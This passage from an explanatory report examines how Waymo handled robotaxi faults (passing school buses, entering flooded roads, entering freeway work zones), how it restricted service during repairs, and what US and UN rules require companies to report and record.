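Comparing two overlapping lists of violations also gives an estimate of how many both sources missed. Suppose the company's monitor finds 30 violations and the bus cameras find 20, with 12 on both lists. The monitor caught 12 of the 20 violations that the cameras recorded, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all violations, there were 30/0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 38 different violations, so both sources missed about 12. This estimate assumes that the sources miss violations independently, so it is too low if both do worse in heavy rain.

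Road crews and police officers can also report faults, since crews know which lanes they have closed and officers know where they have stopped traffic. A company that gives them a direct way to report a car could hear about a fault within minutes, whereas reports through the press or the post can take weeks.

### Restricting operation during a repair

Waymo's cars kept driving at school hours during the eight weeks between the first known school-bus event and the completed update. The company handled two other faults differently in 2026.

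On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be impassable, but the car only slowed and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted its operations that day, using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It filed a recall for 3,791 vehicles on 6 May, while still developing a permanent fix.

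The second fault involved freeway work zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, the seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the work zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, started updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

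| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway work zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event in the recall report | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Restriction during the repair | None at school hours, according to the district | Same day | After the April events, and again on 19 May |
| Software update | 5–17 November 2025 | In development when Waymo filed the recall | 16–29 June 2026 |
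| Later developments | NHTSA query in November 2026 | Service paused in two states in May | California freeway ban in November 2026 |

Floods and freeways are easier to avoid than school buses. A company can close a freeway to its cars with a map setting, but school buses stop all over a city. They run at known hours, though, so software can use a clock and a school calendar to ban driving at those times.

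On the evidence available in November 2025, the case for some restriction was stronger than Waymo's case for continuing, because Waymo could not yet have shown that the fix worked by pointing to school bus encounters its cars had handled correctly. Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the fault, and its Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. If its cars are as safe on average as it claims, replacing them with human drivers for several hours a day might increase injuries. But that average covers all driving, and the district was asking about the one situation in which the cars had a known fault. Waymo would have lost some rides during a pause of a few weeks, and fewer under a narrower measure, such as keeping cars away from streets with bus stops at those hours.

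A restriction has to cover enough roads and weather conditions. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This suggests that the limits from 20 April were too narrow.

It also has to last until there is evidence that the repair works. On 5 November, 19 weeks after Waymo began returning to freeways, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into work zones. The ban will stay in force until the company demonstrates effective corrections. Waymo also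 suspended freeway rides in all its other markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

Engineers get no evidence about freeway driving from cars that are kept off freeways. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. These tests gather evidence more slowly than normal service because fewer cars take part, but they expose the software to real work zones without relying on it alone. When driverless service resumes, the company could stage the release, starting with a few cars and routes.

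### What companies must report and record

US crash-reporting rules would not have revealed the school-bus violations, because companies do not have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires them to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. A 2025 amendment set a five-day deadline for the most serious crashes, such as those that kill or hospitalize someone, and allows monthly reports for lesser ones.

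Regulators can ask for much more once they open an investigation. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident, which software version was running, and whether the car was inside its ODD. It requested video from 30 seconds before contact for crashes, and from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after for incidents that weren't reportable. It also asked for the car's planned path and its predictions of what other road users would do, since video alone may not explain a decision. Failing to respond can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. But NHTSA sent this letter only after a media report prompted it to investigate.

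The UN rules on automated driving adopted in June 2026 are meant to involve regulators earlier. They consist of a UN regulation and a global technical regulation, and cover a safety management system, a safety case, in-service monitoring and reporting, and a data recorder. The management system is the manufacturer's process for finding and handling risks throughout a vehicle's life. For a fleet, this includes deciding who can restrict service and on what evidence, which Waymo's Field Safety Committee did for freeways. In-service monitoring checks the claims in the safety case against what happens on the road.

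The recorder is called a DSSAD, short for data storage system for automated driving. Its main purpose is to show whether the software or a person was in control at a given moment. An earlier rule, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, requires a DSSAD that stores the date and time of events such as switching the system on or off, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions.

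A recorder of that kind captures much less than a full decision record. For the Austin incident of 12 January, it could show that the software was driving, but not that the stop arm was out or that a remote agent had answered "No". A fleet operator therefore still needs its own decision records, which should include every exchange with remote assistance.

The two UN instruments also have different legal force. A UN regulation applies in countries that have adopted it under a 1958 agreement, which the US hasn't joined. The global technical regulation falls under a separate 1998 agreement, which the US has joined. A country that votes for such a regulation must begin its own process for adopting it, but the regulation doesn't bind companies there until that process is complete. In the meantime, a US fleet's duties come from NHTSA's orders and from state regulators such as California's.
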